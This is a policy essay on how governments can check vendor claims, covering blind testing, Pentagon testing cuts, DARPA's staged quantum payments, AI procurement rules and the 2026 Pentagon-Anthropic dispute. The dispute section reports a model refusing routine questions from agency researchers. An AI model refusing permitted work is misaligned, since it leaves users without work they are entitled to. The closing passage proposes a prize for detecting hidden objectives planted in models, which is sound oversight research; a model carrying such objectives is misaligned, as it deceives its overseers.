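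A blind test would have settled the matter in an afternoon, and the tester would have needed no knowledge of physics. Someone hides explosives in one of ten sealed boxes, and neither the operator nor the observer knows which. Over 20 rounds, an operator who is guessing will find the right box twice on average, and has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it six or more times.

An early warning came in November 2009, when Rod Nordland reported in *The New York Times* that two of the paper's employees had driven through nine checkpoints with rifles and ammunition in the car without guards finding them. Britain banned exports of the detectors to Iraq and Afghanistan in January 2010, and a London court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison in 2013. Iraq's prime minister did not order the police to stop using the detectors until July 2016, after a bombing in Baghdad killed about 300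 people.

Lack of expertise only partly explains the purchase, because Iraqi courts also convicted the general in charge of the bomb squad of corruption. An official who has taken a bribe won't arrange a blind test, or will ignore its result, so a buyer needs a tester with no stake in the sale.

### The Pentagon's own testers

In 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in testing or in combat, Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee the tests that the armed services run on their new weapons. The director, whom the Senate confirms, reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, says that operational testing checks whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical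 specifications. The distinction also matters for AI, because a model can meet the benchmark score in a contract and still fail when tired staff use it with incomplete data.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. The order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025), called the functions it cut redundant or not required by law and claimed savings of more than $300 million a year.

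Accounts differ on how many people worked at the office before the order. A defence official counted 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), while a lawmakers' letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, add up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The office also cut its oversight list from 265 weapons programmes to 173. On GAO's figures, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the order, nearly six just after it and about four by January.

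Those averages leave out the contractors and don't reflect the loss of expertise. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they didn't know, and that more weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor support stopped. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its evidence about the risks comes largely from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a bigger office, and it concerns the office's capacity more than any particular failed weapon. Still, someone without the relevant expertise probably couldn't oversee a test as well as the specialist they replaced.

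The Pentagon's buyers may also be able to avoid the testers. Some weapons go through a faster route called middle-tier acquisition, and the testers' office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers also wrote that the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by 31 July.

Congress had protected the office's existence and reporting line, but the defence secretary still removed most of its staff. A law creating a similar testing office for AI purchases could also set a minimum number of specialists, require public reports and cover every purchase above a certain size, including those made through faster procurement routes.

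### Paying quantum companies in stages

DARPA faces a version of the verification problem with quantum computers, machines that would use quantum physics to solve some problems that ordinary computers can't. Companies claim they will soon build useful ones, and few officials could judge those claims. In 2024 DARPA created the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose value exceeds its cost, and the initiative pays companies more as its checks get harder.

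| Stage | Usual length | Most a company can receive | What the government team examines | Active companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | $1 million | Whether the design is plausible | 2 |
| B | 12 months | $15 million | The development plan, its risks and proposed prototypes | 7 |
| C | About 3 years | $300 million | Components and prototypes, tested directly | 6 |

In the first stage, DARPA mostly pays for information. Its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) offers up to $150,000 after an opening meeting, $500,000 after a review of the draft design and $350,000 for the final report. DARPA selected 18 companies for Stage A in April 2025 and 11 for Stage B that November. Maximum payments to all of them would have totaled $183 million, less than the ceiling for one company in Stage C. DARPA can therefore examine many doubtful claims before it commits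 much money to any of them.

The rules also make companies risk their own money. Stage C payments in any year can't exceed half of what the company spends on developing its quantum computer that year, so a company has to spend at least $600 million in total to collect the full $300 million. A company that privately doubted its design would have less reason to apply, as it would if it had to pay a fee or post a bond, but the cap doesn't deter a company that sincerely believes in a design that won't work.

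According to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*, Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C on 7 October 2026. No company has yet shown that it can build the quantum computer, but DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one will by 2033. DARPA's list leaves out companies that are between stages, so a company missing from it has not necessarily failed.

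Investors may treat each promotion as an endorsement. IonQ called its promotion a "significant vote of confidence" and announced an agreement worth up to $300 million, though it noted that most of the funding depends on later decisions. This publicity may be worth more to a company than the early payments, and it gives the company a reason to cooperate with the examiners.

The programme depends heavily on the team of quantum specialists that DARPA assembled to do the checking. Staged payment reduces the money the government risks while the specialists work, but it can't replace them. The programme's question is also easier to answer than an AI overseer's, because a demonstration can prove that a quantum computer works but not that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

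### What public buyers ask AI vendors for

American civilian agencies work under two memos that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If the system falls short, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver. M-25-22 covers purchasing. Agencies are to avoid dependence on one vendor, keep vendors from training models on non-public government data without consent, and write testing and monitoring into contracts. Neither memo covers national security systems.

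A third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI". Vendors of language models have to supply their acceptable use policy, a description of the model and guidance for users, all of which they write themselves, along with a way to report outputs that break the order's principles.

In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Claude, Anthropic's model, had received the government's highest security certification for cloud services that handle unclassified data, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That certification concerns how well a service protects data, so it doesn't show how the model inside the service will behave.

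Britain's Procurement Act 2023 took effect in February 2025. For most public contracts above £5 million, the buyer must set at least three performance indicators and publish the vendor's results every year. The buyer is exempt if it decides that indicators couldn't appropriately measure the vendor's performance. An agency could easily publish how many flaws a security tool found, but a vendor's promise that the tool has no hidden objectives would probably fall under the exemption. Central government departments must also publish records of the significant algorithmic tools they use.

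The EU offers public buyers optional model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires the vendor to supply technical documentation, manage risks, keep logs and submit to audits.

These rules give an agency better documentation and sometimes a right to check it. Only the testing requirements produce evidence that doesn't depend on the vendor's own claims, and they mostly leave the agency to work out what a good test is.

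### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power in a different kind of dispute, over who decides what the military may do with a model. It had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

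Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that a vendor shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised these concerns.

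At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, though it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

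| Law behind the designation | Court | Ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in California | Unlawful (27 August) | A permanent injunction blocks the designation and the wider ban |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) | The exclusion stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

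The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. The judge also thought Hegseth's two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose whatever vendor it liked, but found the broad penalties illegal.

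The appeals court applied a broader definition of supply chain risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that FASCSA covers risks from "any person", while the other law concerns an "adversary". The majority concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.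 Claude's refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. According to the California court, that agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, and the company worked promptly to fix the problem.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

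Neither side's preferred contract would have verified that Claude was safe, because the model would have been the same with or without the two restrictions. Anthropic, the vendor, was the side that lacked information here, because it couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. It also had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

A contract could more easily address the Pentagon's worry about refusals. The Pentagon could have given Claude 3,000 typical military tasks and counted the refusals. If there were none, it could have been 95 per cent confident that the refusal rate on such tasks was below 0.1 per cent. The test would be less informative about unusual operations, where a refusal might be most likely. It also would not settle who should decide whether Claude may control a weapon, which the two sides disagreed about from the start.

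### How much influence the money buys

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year. The Pentagon therefore accounted for at most 2 per cent of the company's revenue. That September, Anthropic raised $13 billion from private investors, 65 times the agreement's total ceiling of $200 million. Its revenue has grown greatly since, so a contract of that size now matters even less.

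Federal agencies sometimes pay much less. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, so withholding a fifth of the price would put no real financial pressure on either company. Low prices save public money now, but they remove one of the few ways to put pressure on developers without expertise. Agencies that build their work around a cheap product may also find it hard to stop using it when the price goes up.

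A normal contract gives the government limited influence over a frontier developer's main decisions. If an agency withholds 20 per cent of a $100 million contract, the developer risks losing $20 million. A developer that expects to gain $500 million from launching a model early will accept that loss. But it could easily decide to fix a fault that only government users care about to avoid losing the same $20 million.

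Governments can have more influence through other companies. Hegseth's ban would have made military contractors choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and the California court found that the measures threatened to cripple the company. In April the appeals court, which was considering different measures, saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reports. In any case, a regulator should be wary of copying the ban, because a penalty that large is most dangerous when officials can't tell whether the company deserves it. A contract condition adopted by every federal agency would reach many of the same companies with less risk of abuse.

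The government also depends on its vendors. The Pentagon gave itself six months to replace Claude and kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the ban. By August the government was discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model. If, for example, leaving a vendor would cost an agency $30 million in new software, retraining and delay, the vendor can ignore a $10 million dispute because it knows the agency won't leave over it. Agencies can strengthen their position by keeping a second vendor's system running alongside the first and by insisting on data formats that let them switch. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, excluding one also improves the bargaining position of the rest.

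### Paying for safety research

Governments can also pay for the development of methods for checking AI, which might eventually let them write better contracts. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project's partners include Anthropic and Amazon. Industry money makes the fund larger, but a government should not let companies choose which research the fund supports, because the most useful research may expose faults in their products. The institute also gives away Inspect, a software toolkit for building and running tests of AI models.

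There is little direct evidence that such spending changes how developers behave. A developer will probably adopt a method that is cheap or improves its product, but it has less reason to adopt one that delays a launch, even if the research behind it is good.

Public testing of face recognition is an encouraging precedent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets companies submit face recognition software, runs it on photographs the companies have never seen and publishes the results. It reported in 2018 that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent in 2014. Better machine learning explains most of the improvement, but the published rankings also gave companies a reason to compete on accuracy and let buyers compare products without understanding how they worked. NIST could measure accuracy because it had the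 right answer for every photograph.

A prize could extend the approach to hidden objectives. Specialists would build 20 models, plant a hidden objective in about half of them, chosen at random, and offer $50 million for a method that classified at least 18 correctly. A team that guessed would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts. If 50 teams entered, the chance that any of them won by luck would be about 1 per cent. If every team failed, the government would pay only for building the models.

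The winning method might still miss objectives that arose by accident, and no developer would have to use it. A government could require the method for systems it buys by including it in the acceptance test, and would then be paying for a result that someone other than the vendor could check.
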